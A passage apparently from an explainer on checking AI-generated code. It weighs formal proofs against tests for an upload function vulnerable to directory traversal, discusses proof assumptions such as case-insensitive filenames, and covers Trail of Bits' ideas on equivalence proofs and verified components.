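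For the upload function, a proof would have an advantage over tests. A tester has to think of `../settings.py`, and then of `....//settings.py` after the first repair. A specification could require that an upload never changes anything outside the `uploads` folder, which covers both names and every other trick of this kind, including those its writer doesn't know. A second requirement, that an upload never changes an existing file, would protect the first customer's `invoice.pdf`.

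Both proofs would depend on assumptions about the computer. A proof might assume that files with different names are different files. On a Mac, `Invoice.pdf` and `invoice.pdf` are normally the same file, so the program could overwrite a customer's invoice even though the proof has no errors. A similar clash of names crashed Vendetect. Someone who knows the system therefore has to check the assumptions as well as the requirements.

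Sometimes the old program can serve as the specification. Trail of Bits wants tools that can prove a model's change preserves the code's intended behaviour. For a refactoring, proving that the old and new versions behave identically would be enough. Reviewers are especially reluctant to accept generated refactorings based on tests alone, so such a proof could save them a lot of reading. However, the new version would also keep the old one's faults, including a hole in the upload function.

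Proof can greatly reduce the need to read code when people can state exactly what they want. It is little help in deciding whether a web page is easy to use or solves the customer's problem. It also requires a formal specification, which few programmers have ever written, so a small company might find it easier to hire someone who can review Python.

Such a company could instead rely on specialists elsewhere. Trail of Bits suggests that models should assemble software from parts that experts have already verified, instead of writing, for example, their own login systems. With a verified component for file uploads, the programmer would not need to understand directory traversal, but would still have to notice if the agent wrote its own upload code instead.
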